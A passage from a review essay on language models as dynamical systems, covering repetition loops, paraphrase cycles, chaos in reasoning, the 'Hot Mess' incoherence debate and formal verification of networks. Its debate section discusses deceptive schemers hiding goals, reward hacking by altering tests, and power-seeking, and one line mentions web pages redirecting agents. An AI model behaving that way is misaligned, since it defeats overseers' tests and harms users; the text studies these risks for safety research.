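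The measured difference between conditions is hard to interpret. Ugail and Howard chose the ideal value of the first measure from recordings of people who were awake, and there is no particular reason why it should suit a transformer. They damaged layers 20 to 23 but recorded much earlier layers, which the damage can affect only by changing the text that the model then reads. So the index may largely reflect differences in the text. A count of repeated words would probably identify the repetition prompts just as well. The index would have to distinguish the conditions better than such simple statistics to show that "regime" means much more than "kind of text".

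### Repetition loops

At low temperatures, small models often get stuck repeating a phrase. When Farid had GPT-2 and Pythia-160M continue 40 prompts for 320 tokens, always taking the highest-scoring token, each model ended in a loop on 37 of them. A typical loop was 22 or 23 tokens long.

As long as a model stays in a loop, we know the context in advance, so we can calculate the exact chance of leaving. Suppose that the next token in the loop leads its only serious rival by a score of $\Delta$. The chance of choosing the rival is then

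$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta/T}}$$

In GPT-2, the smallest lead within a repetition had a median of 0.36 on the second repetition and 3.63 on the twentieth. At a temperature of 0.5, this increase lowers the chance of leaving the loop at that token from 33% to 0.07%. At a temperature of 1, the chance on the twentieth repetition would still be 2.6%.

Farid compares this to a particle that heat can knock out of a well, except that the well gets deeper while the particle is in it. He proves that at low temperatures the chance of escape depends exponentially on $\Delta/T$, as it does for a particle. This follows almost directly from the formula that turns scores into probabilities, so it reveals little about what happens inside the model. His finding that the lead grows and then levels off in most loops is more informative. A loop whose lead levels off eventually ends at any temperature above zero,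 unless the text stops first. In GPT-2, half the loops survived for a single repetition at a temperature of 0.67, and for 1,024 repetitions at 0.40. Larger Pythia models needed higher temperatures to escape. The temperature at which half the loops survived for 16 repetitions rose from 0.43 with 70 million weights to 0.64 with a billion.

GPT-2 produced coherent text most often at a temperature of 0.8, where automatic measures of repetition and surprise classed 82% of its texts as coherent. The share was below 25% at both 0.6 and 0.9.

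Farid is the only author of the preprint, works at a company, and used an AI assistant to search the literature, draft text, and write and run the experiments, so independent support for these results matters. Chen and Wang (2026) provide some support in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*. They repeated sentences up to 200 times in the contexts of eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights and measured the probability that each model would continue the repetition. They agree with Farid that a model using ordinary sampling always has some chance of leaving the loop.

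Instead of ordinary sampling, many programs use methods such as *top-p* sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, for example 0.9, and discards the rest. If the loop's next token has a probability of 0.92, it is the only one kept. With this threshold, between 71% and 100% of the repeated texts were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, whereas none were under ordinary sampling. Whether the text can leave a loop therefore depends on the sampling method as well as the model.

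Programs can also penalise repetition, but Chen and Wang found a gap in DRY, a popular penalty that grows with the length of the repeated passage. To protect formatting, DRY restarts its count at each new line, colon or quotation mark. When the longest stretch between such marks was six tokens, 61% of locked texts stayed locked, compared with 0.2% when it was eight. A model filling in a form or writing structured data is therefore more likely to stay stuck than one writing prose.

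"Attractor" is close to its literal meaning here if we look only at recent tokens. Farid's attempts to break loops resemble the test of pushing a system and watching it return. When he raised the temperature each time a loop began, exact loops in GPT-2 fell from 68% of texts to 6%, but 94% of the texts remained repetitive. The higher temperature changed the next few tokens but left the repeated text in the context. The pull also has a statistical explanation, since anyone who had read the same sentence twenty times in a row would expect it again. This explains why the loop attracts the model and is not evidence against the attraction.

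### Rewriting the same text

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to paraphrase English sentences, then to paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds. Each round started from only the previous paraphrase, so the state is a single text that is replaced each time. Unlike a growing context, this state can recur exactly.

The paraphrases tended to alternate between two similar sets of wordings. Wang and colleagues measured this with a score, $\tau$, which is 1 minus the average edit distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier. The distance is 0 for identical texts and 1 for completely different ones. On English sentences, $\tau$ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A model that copied its input every time would score 1, so a high $\tau$ alone doesn't prove that there is a cycle. Better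 evidence is that texts from even rounds resembled one another more than they resembled texts from odd rounds.

The alternation continued when the researchers chose one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they switched between four different models. It also appeared in other tasks, such as polishing a text. These changes are a reasonable substitute for a direct perturbation, and they make the two-step cycle one of the better-measured attractors in this field. However, the cycle is only approximate, and the runs were short, at 15 rounds. The researchers also generated ten candidates per round and kept the most probable, which favoured stability.

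If a model's most likely paraphrase of wording A is B, and its most likely paraphrase of B is A, the text will alternate between the two, so we can explain the cycle without any hidden mechanism. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that paraphrasing can be reversed. This also explains cycles that continue after a change of model, as long as the models tend to produce similar paraphrases.

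In 2025 Anthropic reported a less controlled example, in which conversations between two copies of a Claude model repeatedly drifted towards expressions of gratitude and spiritual themes. Both copies have the same tendencies and each responds to the other, so a slight preference for warm, reflective replies could build up over many turns. Anthropic called the pattern an attractor state, which implies that the conversations would tend to return to these themes after being disturbed. Researchers could test this by introducing an unrelated subject late in such conversations and comparing how often they return to the old themes with how often fresh conversations reach them.

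### How much text moves a loop?

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, another single-author preprint, did perturb such loops, feeding GPT-4o-mini's output back to it for 30 steps and inserting text along the way. In the main tests, the inserted text was a passage of 5 to 400 tokens written to look like a natural continuation. In loops that kept their whole history, he inserted up to 3,000 tokens. To see where a run ended, he converted the text into vectors and sorted them into clusters, which he treats as basins.

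In loops that add each output to a growing transcript, two matching runs ended in different clusters about 35% of the time because of random sampling alone. Inserting about 40 tokens into one of the runs raised this to 50%, and even inserting 400 tokens added only about 32 percentage points to the baseline. Without that baseline, the loops would have seemed much easier to redirect than they were.

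Kaplanski also tested whether the effect lasted by counting the runs that changed cluster right after the insertion and were still outside their original cluster at the end. A stricter count included only those that ended in the same cluster they had first moved to.

| What the loop remembers | Tokens inserted | Still outside the original cluster | Still in the same new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
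| Last 12,000 characters | 400 | 36% | about 16% |
| Everything | 1,500 | 75–80% | 51% |

When the loop kept all earlier text in its context, the first count passed 50% at about 400 tokens. When it kept less, the inserted text had usually dropped out of the context before the end, and most runs didn't stay away.

The effect of the insertions was measured, but basins are an interpretation of it, and this pattern fits that interpretation poorly. If the insertion had pushed a loop into another basin, the loop should have stayed there after the text was gone. It seems more likely that the inserted text kept influencing the model for as long as the model could read it. The clusters don't show whether basins exist, because a clustering program divides up the vectors either way, much as Kolen's observer found a machine that wasn't there by dividing a range into quarters.

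Loops that replace the whole text at each step seemed to switch almost every time, but mostly because the insertion became the new text. When Kaplanski showed the model the insertion without storing it, only 12–32% of runs switched. In tests of whether a malicious web page could redirect an AI agent, the rule for what the agent remembers may therefore matter as much as the model.

### Is a chain of thought chaotic?

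*Chaos in reason* bases its claim of chaos mainly on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The researchers ran the model at temperature zero, which removes random sampling, and made tiny changes to the vectors of the prompt's tokens. They then compared the runs token by token.

In about 90% of pairs, both runs first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Once their tokens differed, the distance grew quickly. Exponential curves generally fit these distances poorly. The researchers conclude that they can't reliably estimate an overall Lyapunov exponent because tokens are discrete, so they instead use the number of tokens before the first difference.

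We would expect a long wait followed by a jump when two tokens are nearly tied, as with the rounding errors discussed earlier. After the jump, the two runs are continuing different texts, which would drift apart in any model that reads its context. One could check this by replacing one word by hand with a near-synonym and seeing whether the runs separate in the same way. If they did, the separation would be evidence of the effect of changing a word, not of exponential growth inside the model.

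The other evidence for chaos depends partly on the choice of distance measure. For the same pair of runs, some measures showed a gradual separation and others a sudden step. The estimated dimension of the trajectories also changed with the measure, so the researchers treat it only as a rough indicator. They also plotted which moments in a run had similar hidden states, and found short diagonal lines like those in plots of known chaotic systems. Some of the more regular patterns came from the model writing numbered lists. The resemblance to chaotic systems does not establish chaos, because ordinary text also returns to similar phrases and topics without being chaotic.

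The most informative experiment limited how far back the model could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. They separated almost at once with very short windows and after a delay with long ones. With intermediate windows, the runs stayed identical because identical new tokens filled the window before the altered prompt could change any of them. This is good evidence that attention carries the difference forward from the prompt. It also shows that the difference can vanish once the prompt is outside the window, whereas in a chaotic system even a tiny difference would normally keep growing.

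Researchers have therefore measured the sensitivity in one small model, but not chaos in the strict sense. The evidence for chaos is stronger in an altered form of generation that feeds an average of the possible next tokens' vectors back into the model. According to Farid, Jones (2026) found positive finite-time Lyapunov exponents in this form and proved by computer that it has periodic orbits. Farid notes that nobody has yet measured the corresponding exponent for ordinary generation, which chooses a single token in each round.

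## Does calling models dynamical systems change what failures to expect?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hot Mess of AI* that language models are dynamical systems first and become optimizers only through training. An *optimizer* is a system that moves towards whatever scores best on a fixed measure, like a route planner looking for the shortest route. They argue that good optimizers are hard to make, so they expect the failures of very capable models to look more like industrial accidents than like the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

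Many accounts of AI risk assume the opposite, that a highly capable system with a slightly wrong goal will pursue it consistently for a long time and may seize power along the way. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, questioned that assumption in 2023. He asked a small group of scientists to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Some of the scientists ranked them by intelligence and others by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey is weak evidence, because the raters often disagreed about coherence and people may find it harder to identify the goals of a clever entity than those of a simple one.

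### The argument

Written out in steps, the argument of the 2026 paper is as follows:

1. A language model that writes text or takes actions follows a trajectory through a state space with very many dimensions. It acts as an optimizer only if training makes it one.
2. Systems that optimize a fixed loss (a quantity to be made as small as possible) have *measure zero* among all dynamical systems.
3. Larger models have more possible states and actions, which makes it harder still to turn them into optimizers.
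4. Random variation builds up along a trajectory unless something corrects it, and many actions in the real world can't be undone.
5. So when capable models fail at long tasks, they will tend to fail inconsistently.

Hägele and colleagues offer the first four steps as motivating observations and did not test them as mechanisms. In the accompanying blog post, they go further and claim that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

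A set has measure zero if it takes up no room in the space around it, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. A point picked at random from the sheet has no real chance of landing exactly on the line. For an example with dynamical systems, take two variables that follow the rule

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = px + qy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = rx + sy$$

Such a system always moves straight downhill on some fixed loss only if $q$ and $r$ are equal. Four numbers picked at random will almost never meet that condition, so the claim is true in this strict sense.

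The claim that such systems have measure zero is false if the system only has to keep getting closer to a target at the origin, by any route. If we draw the four numbers that define a two-variable system from a standard normal distribution, about 15% of the systems do this. With three variables the share is about 2.5%, and it keeps shrinking quickly as we add more. Systems that make steady progress towards a goal are therefore rare among random high-dimensional systems.

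Rarity is a weak reason to expect failure. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM quotes an objection generated by the model Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. Training pushes systems hard towards useful behaviour rather than picking them at random. One of the researchers agreed and replied that this was the point, since developers have to work hard for almost every property they want.

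The reply is fair, but the argument is still incomplete, because aiming at the intended goal is also a rare property. To predict inconsistent failures, we need a reason to think that training gets the goal right before it makes the model reliable at reaching it. We can't get that reason by counting how many systems have each property.

Whether variation builds up also depends on the system. Imagine a quantity that keeps a fraction $a$ of its deviation at each step and receives fresh random noise with a variance of 1. If $a = 1$, the variance after 100 steps is 100. If $a = 0.9$, it levels off at about 5.3, because the system keeps pulling itself back towards an attractor. So some dynamical systems correct their own noise, and it takes measurements to find out how far a language model does. (The existing ones show sensitivity to small changes but not chaos in the strict sense.)

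### Optimizers and algorithms

The contrast between dynamical systems and optimizers is not van Gelder's. He sorted systems by the kind of rule they follow, whereas the word "optimizer" describes where the rule leads. Gradient descent, the training rule described earlier, is a standard example of an optimizer. For the loss $f(x) = x^2/2$ and a learning rate of $\eta$, each step changes $x$ by $-\eta x$, so the size of the change depends on the distance from the minimum. That makes gradient descent a quantitative system by van Gelder's definition. Both of his kinds of system include some that optimize and some that don't:

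| | Algorithmic description | Dynamical description |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizes | a route planner that compares every route | a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl and stops |
| Doesn't optimize | the two-state machine that checks for an odd number of 1s | a pendulum without friction |

Evidence that a language model is a dynamical system, even in van Gelder's demanding sense, is therefore not evidence against its being an optimizer. The first version of the blog post suggested otherwise with the sentence "LLMs are dynamical systems, not optimizers". After criticism, Hägele and colleagues changed this to "natively dynamical systems, not optimizers", which is easier to defend as a claim about models before training gives them a goal.

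### Bias and variance

The experiments don't depend on any of this. Hägele and colleagues ran the same model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

*Bias* is how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct answer, and *variance* is how much its behaviour varies between runs. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

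The measure is easiest to understand on SWE-bench, a benchmark where models repair faults in real software and automatic tests check the result. If a model passes a test in a share $p$ of its runs, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Here are three tests:

| Runs that pass, out of 30 | Error | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
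| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The total error is 1.5 and the total variance 0.25, so the error-incoherence is about 17%. This is the chance that the model would pass if we picked one of its failures at random and reran that test. A test that the model never passes counts entirely as bias, whether the model is pursuing a wrong goal or just can't solve the problem.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion weights. Besides SWE-bench, the tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Some of the safety questions were open-ended and had no correct answer to measure bias against, so the researchers turned those answers into vectors and measured only how widely the vectors were spread.

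### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them and found that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every frontier model and every kind of task they tested. In an example they chose for its unusually high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers about being disconnected in almost every run.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. The researchers therefore compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning but had clearly higher error-incoherence. Runs with more actions on SWE-bench showed the same pattern.

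*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* replies that this comparison is inconclusive. For many questions, a short chain of reasoning can plausibly justify only one or two of the answers, while a long chain can justify more. Longer answers would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering.

Another result counts against length as the cause. When the researchers set the models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning made models inconsistent, error-incoherence should have risen. More likely, a model reasons at length when its probability is spread across several answers, which also makes its answers vary between runs. Length would then be a useful warning sign, but cutting the reasoning short wouldn't make the model more consistent.

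For o4-mini on the science questions, averaging $E$ answers divided the variance by about $E$ and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. An agent can't use this method to correct an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

### Larger models

The results for model size are mixed. In larger Qwen3 models, error-incoherence was lower on easy general knowledge questions and higher on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy. Error-incoherence on the hardest group also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. RobertM objects that the paper's summary emphasizes the settings where larger models did worse. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions, and he thinks some of the other increases look like noise.

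One of the researchers answered that inconsistency clearly increases with intelligence or size in two of the three kinds of evidence, the 2023 survey and an experiment with artificial optimizers. That is true, but the survey measured opinions and the experiment used tiny models. The finding that size doesn't reliably remove inconsistency seems sound, though the evidence that size increases it is much weaker.

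The measure-zero argument left open whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to reach that goal reliably. The experiment with artificial optimizers addresses this question.

1. The researchers defined a bowl-shaped loss with four variables, fifty times more strongly curved in one direction than in another.
2. An ordinary optimizer went down the bowl from 20,000 random starting points, in steps with a fixed length of 0.005.
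3. Transformers with between about 47,000 and 5 million weights learned to predict each step, written out as digits.
4. Each transformer then made 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 new starting points, and the researchers measured where it ended up relative to the bottom of the bowl.

Larger transformers reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it over many steps.

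But "variance" has a different meaning here. The transformers always chose their most probable digit, so the variance comes from differences between starting points, not from random sampling. Even the optimizer they were copying would have some variance, because its steps never get shorter and it keeps stepping over the bottom of the bowl without settling. If its final positions are scattered evenly around the bottom, its bias is almost zero and nearly all of its tiny error counts as incoherence. A nearly perfect copy would get the same score, so high error-incoherence doesn't by itself show that a model optimizes badly.

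RobertM doubts that the experiment is evidence about dangerous systems, since the small transformers missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were inclined towards another one. The researcher replied that trends in loss have often carried over from toy systems to large models, and that he trusts such trends more than thought experiments. That record is a good reason to take small experiments seriously, but it concerns total loss, and nobody has yet shown that the split between bias and variance also carries over.

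### Different failures with the same score

The word "incoherence" caused much of the dispute. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent takes actions that work against each other, but the experiments measure only whether errors repeat from run to run. One of the researchers accepted this criticism, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for safety. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence" instead, though the abstract in the conference listing still uses "incoherence".

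A model can be consistent within a run and inconsistent between runs. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions differently in each run, then competently acts on that misreading. Its error-incoherence would be high, although each run would look coherent on its own. Something similar happens in mathematics. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that errors in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights often appeared early and then spread through steps that made sense locally. The model could sometimes still reach the right answer when it tried again from the same point.

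Another LessWrong writer writes that an agent may fail because it loses track of information it was given, doesn't look for information it needs, or weighs its values wrongly. He predicts that lost information accounts for most of the inconsistency in long tasks, and proposes repeating the relevant facts just before the decision to see whether the agent acts correctly. Nobody seems to have run this test on the paper's data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) offers some indirect support for his prediction. In 2,847 failed reasoning traces from 12 models, the most common failure, at 35%, was mixing up an element's position and carrying the mistake forward, which the paper attributes to attention spread too thinly over a long text. However, these tasks required models to track a changing state, so tracking errors were to be expected.

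RobertM also complains that the paper assumes away *deceptive schemers*, models that hide a wrong goal until they can act on it. The researcher answers that a schemer would show up as bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted. But a schemer that behaves well in every test makes no errors there, so it adds nothing to the bias or variance until it acts.

### Evidence from later models

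Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025. Nobody seems to have directly replicated them on newer models, though several studies from 2026 measure related things.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model development, and that even the newest models were not consistently better at repeating their results across its two benchmarks. In contrast, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that on every benchmark except one about health, newer models were more likely to solve a task again if they could solve it at all.

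However, greater reliability does not always mean lower error-incoherence. For example, a new model might pass one test in 95% of runs, up from 50% for the old model, and another in 50% of runs, when the old model never passed it. The new model is better at both tests, but error-incoherence rises from 17% to 54%, because most of the new model's remaining error comes from a test it sometimes passes.

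The strongest current models differ considerably in consistency, even when their abilities are similar. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran each model five times on programming tasks in unfamiliar software. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%, but Astra's score on a given task typically varied by 7.3 points between runs, compared with 13.6 for Opus 5.5. Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks and in at least one run on 36, compared with 9 and 47 for Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 varied most on individual tasks, by 16.9 points, yet had the most stable overall score because the differences averaged out. A stable benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a model will behave consistently when it repeats a task.

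Some failures in newer tests are consistent. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered questions from a graduate economics exam, some of which contained a misleading detail. The detail lowered the share of answers with correct reasoning from about 58% to 46%, but the models still answered consistently. In the Hot Mess paper's terms, a misleading detail causes bias.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested another kind of coherence, whether a model's preferences move steadily in one direction as some feature of the choice changes. Reasoning helped more than size. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed in 58.2% of cases with reasoning, compared with 41.3% for the standard version without it. This is compatible with the finding about long reasoning, since a model can have orderly preferences and still give unpredictable answers to hard questions.

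### If failures are mostly inconsistent

If the central finding holds for future models, testing would be more useful than many people fear. If a failure occurs at random in 1% of runs, 300 runs have a 95% chance of revealing it. Repeating a test helps less with a failure that occurs every time but only under a condition nobody has tried. Copies of a model that fail in different ways are also less likely to coordinate against their users.

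Inconsistent systems can still do great harm. A commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argued that a system good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous whether or not it is a hot mess. Sohl-Dickstein had himself acknowledged that if a system becomes ten times as capable while the share of its ability that serves a single purpose halves, it is still five times as effective at that purpose.

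Hägele and colleagues advise paying relatively more attention to faults in the training objective. These can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted, for example by altering a test instead of repairing the software. They split bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. They expect variance and the first kind of bias to shrink towards zero as models improve, but more capability doesn't correct a badly chosen objective. They therefore worry that consistent failures will come to dominate where the objective is poor. Their prediction of accidents applies best to models that are still imperfect and whose developers specified the right goal.

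## What can be proved about safety under each description?

A proof, unlike a test, can cover inputs nobody has tried. Proofs about algorithms usually work through every case the rules allow, while proofs about dynamical systems usually show that a difference can't grow beyond some size or that the state can't leave some region.

### Is alignment undecidable?

Some researchers cite *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, to argue that nobody can prove an AI system safe. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "never outputs a password". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

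Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume that somebody has already written a *judge*, a program that looks at an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. Now suppose that a verifier could decide this for any model. A programmer could then write a model that works as follows:

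1. It runs the verifier on its own code.
2. If the verifier's answer is "aligned", it gives an unacceptable output.
3. If the answer is "not aligned", it gives only acceptable outputs.

The verifier is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

This argument rules out a single method that works for every model, but particular models can still be proved safe. For example, a program that answers "I can't help with that" to everything never reveals a password. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building models from parts with proven properties instead of checking arbitrary models afterwards. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further and claims that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably, but a laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and most of what it does is still predictable.

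### Fixed networks and unlimited memory

A trained network with a fixed number of bits per activation and a limited context always finishes its computation and has finitely many possible inputs. If each input is $L$ bits long, a checker can run the network on all $2^L$ inputs and pass every output to the judge, so the question is decidable. This check is infeasible in practice for a language model, because 300 bits, or about 19 of GPT-2's tokens, allow more inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

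The limit on the inputs is as important as halting for making alignment decidable, although the title of the 2025 paper suggests that halting is enough. For example, a program that checks whether an even number above 2 is the sum of two primes halts on every input, but nobody knows whether it ever outputs "no".

The same problem arises for transformers. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that read a text and return a label, such as "spam". They ask how hard it is to determine whether any text produces a given label. Many safety checks similarly try to determine whether any input produces a harmful output.

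| Texts and numbers allowed | Can an algorithm always decide? | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Texts of any length, idealised numbers | No | – |
| Texts of at most $n$ tokens | Yes | NP-complete |
| Texts of any length, fixed number of bits per number | Yes | NEXPTIME-hard |

Nobody knows a method that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and mathematicians have proved that no such method exists for NEXPTIME-hard problems. These limits apply to the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to check.

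Undecidability returns when a model can run in a loop with unlimited memory. An AI agent that can read and write files without limit resembles a Turing machine, with the model as the controller and the files as the tape. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the system to stop after a fixed number of steps, which makes the question decidable again as long as the inputs and the replies from tools also have a maximum length. They add that the number of cases should be manageable and give $2^{80}$ as an example, which would take one computer about 38 million years to check at a billion cases per second.

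### Proofs from a reverse-engineered circuit

Knowing how a network works can greatly shorten the work of checking its performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

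The networks give larger numbers more attention and copy what they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. Given 10, 20, 31 and 30, a network puts about 77% of its attention on 31 and nearly all the rest on 30.

A *compact proof* uses such knowledge to cover many inputs with one calculation. For example, the researchers proved that a network of this kind must give the right answer for 5, 9, 40, 20 if it does so for certain simpler sequences, such as 5, 5, 40, 20 and 9, 9, 40, 20. Each simpler sequence contains at most one distinct number besides the largest and the last, so there are far fewer to check. Even shorter proofs group all the numbers well below the largest and make one worst-case assumption about the whole group.

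| Method | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The percentages are averages over the 151 networks. The guarantees hold with certainty, but they concern average accuracy over all inputs, which is not enough to prove that a network never gives a harmful response. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 inputs unproved, and any of them could trigger one.

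Proofs also get weaker as networks get deeper, because a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the researchers can't explain. Suppose 100 unexplained parts each change a score by 0.1, some up and some down. If the directions are random, the total change is usually around 1, but a proof must allow for 10. Gross and colleagues studied networks with only one layer, which contained only attention. When they bounded the errors of several matrices separately, the combined bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee was useless. They suggest that future work could estimate typical errors instead of worst-case ones, but the result would no longer be a proof in the same sense.

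*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes another algorithmic approach to verification, using weighted automata, which are finite-state machines with numbers attached to their transitions.

### Proofs about distances

The simplest proofs under a dynamical description limit how much a network can stretch a difference. A function $F$ has a *Lipschitz constant* $K$ if, for all $x$ and $x'$,

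$$\|F(x') - F(x)\| \le K\,\|x' - x\|$$

Suppose an image classifier scores its top label at least 3 above every other label, and each score has a Lipschitz constant of 10. Changing the image by a distance $\varepsilon$ moves each score by at most $10\varepsilon$, so the lead shrinks by at most $20\varepsilon$. This proves a robustness claim, that every image less than 0.15 away from the original gets the same label.

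It is hard to find a constant that isn't far too large. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid one, but the product doesn't account for one layer shrinking differences that another stretches. Twelve layers of the kind described earlier, each doubling differences in one direction and halving them in the other, can together leave every distance unchanged, yet the product of their constants is $2^{12} = 4096$.

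A *reachable set* is all the states that a system can arrive at from a given set of starting points and inputs. Verifiers usually calculate a simpler shape that encloses it, such as a box. If the enclosure contains no unacceptable output, the safety claim is proved. Otherwise, the network may be unsafe or the enclosure may be too loose, so many verifiers split the inputs into smaller groups and try again.

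For a system that runs indefinitely, one step of this calculation can be enough. Take the one-unit memory described earlier:

$$x_{t+1} = \tanh(2x_t + u_t)$$

Suppose that it holds a 1, that its state lies between 0.707 and 1, and that every input $u_t$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Because tanh is an increasing function, the lowest possible next state comes from the lowest state and the lowest input, and the highest from the highest:

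$$\tanh(2 \times 0.707 - 0.5) \approx 0.723, \qquad \tanh(2 \times 1 + 0.5) \approx 0.987$$

Both results lie between 0.707 and 1, so the interval maps into itself, which makes it an invariant set. The same calculation applies to every later step, so the bit never flips, however long the input sequence. By symmetry, the interval from −1 to −0.707 is also invariant, so a stored 0 never flips either. Multiplying Lipschitz constants would not give a useful bound here, because the constant for one step is 2 and the product after 20 steps is about a million.

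An invariant set can also be described by a *barrier function* $b$, which is at least zero inside the set and negative outside. Here $b(x) = x - 0.707$ works, and the proof shows that $b$ can't become negative once it is zero or more. A *Lyapunov function* is used to prove that a system approaches a particular state. It is zero at that state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If the memory's weight is 0.5 instead of 2 and there is no input, $|x|$ is a Lyapunov function for the state 0, because each step at least halves $|x|$.

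Engineers also use barrier functions to correct a controller while it runs. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes a *safety filter*, which makes the smallest change to a command that keeps the system in the safe set. In a simple version, the command must satisfy

$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\alpha\,b$$

Let $b$ be a robot's distance from a wall, and let $\alpha$ be 0.5 per second. The robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away, but only at up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.2 metres away, so it never hits the wall. The proof requires that the filter can always find a command within this speed limit and that the robot obeys it.

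### How large a network can verifiers handle?

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between seven verification tools on 25 groups of tasks. In each task, a tool has limited time to prove that a network has some property or to find an input that violates it. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

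The largest network entered was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The difficulty also depends on the kind of layers and on how many input values can change, which in VGG16's tasks ranged from a single pixel to the whole image. The two vision transformers are a better guide for language models. They had two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 weights, while a language model with 8 billion weights is about 100,000 times as large. They classified only about 60% of images correctly. A tool had 100 seconds to prove that their label for one small image would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. The tasks about Lyapunov functions used a network with only 275 weights to control a simulated drone.

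Some positive verdicts in the contest were not proofs. For larger networks, the tool NNV includes a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. SobolBox, another tool, samples many inputs and reports a property as satisfied when the confidence level is high enough. Its developers call this approach unsound.

### Learned barriers for language models

Engineers know the location of a wall that a robot must avoid, but nobody has a formula for the harmful states of a language model, so researchers train a second network to act as the barrier function.

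*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) recorded the vectors at layer 20 while models wrote safe and unsafe responses. It then trained small networks whose combined output should be positive for vectors from safe responses and negative for those from unsafe ones. During generation, its program corrects a token's vector whenever it violates the barrier condition.

The researchers proved that the corrected vector satisfies the condition, under a simplified one-step model in which the program can move the vector freely. They state that their guarantee depends on the learned barrier separating safe text from harmful text, which the proof does not establish. They measured the effect on text by experiment, and the table shows the percentage of attacks that produced harmful text before and after steering.

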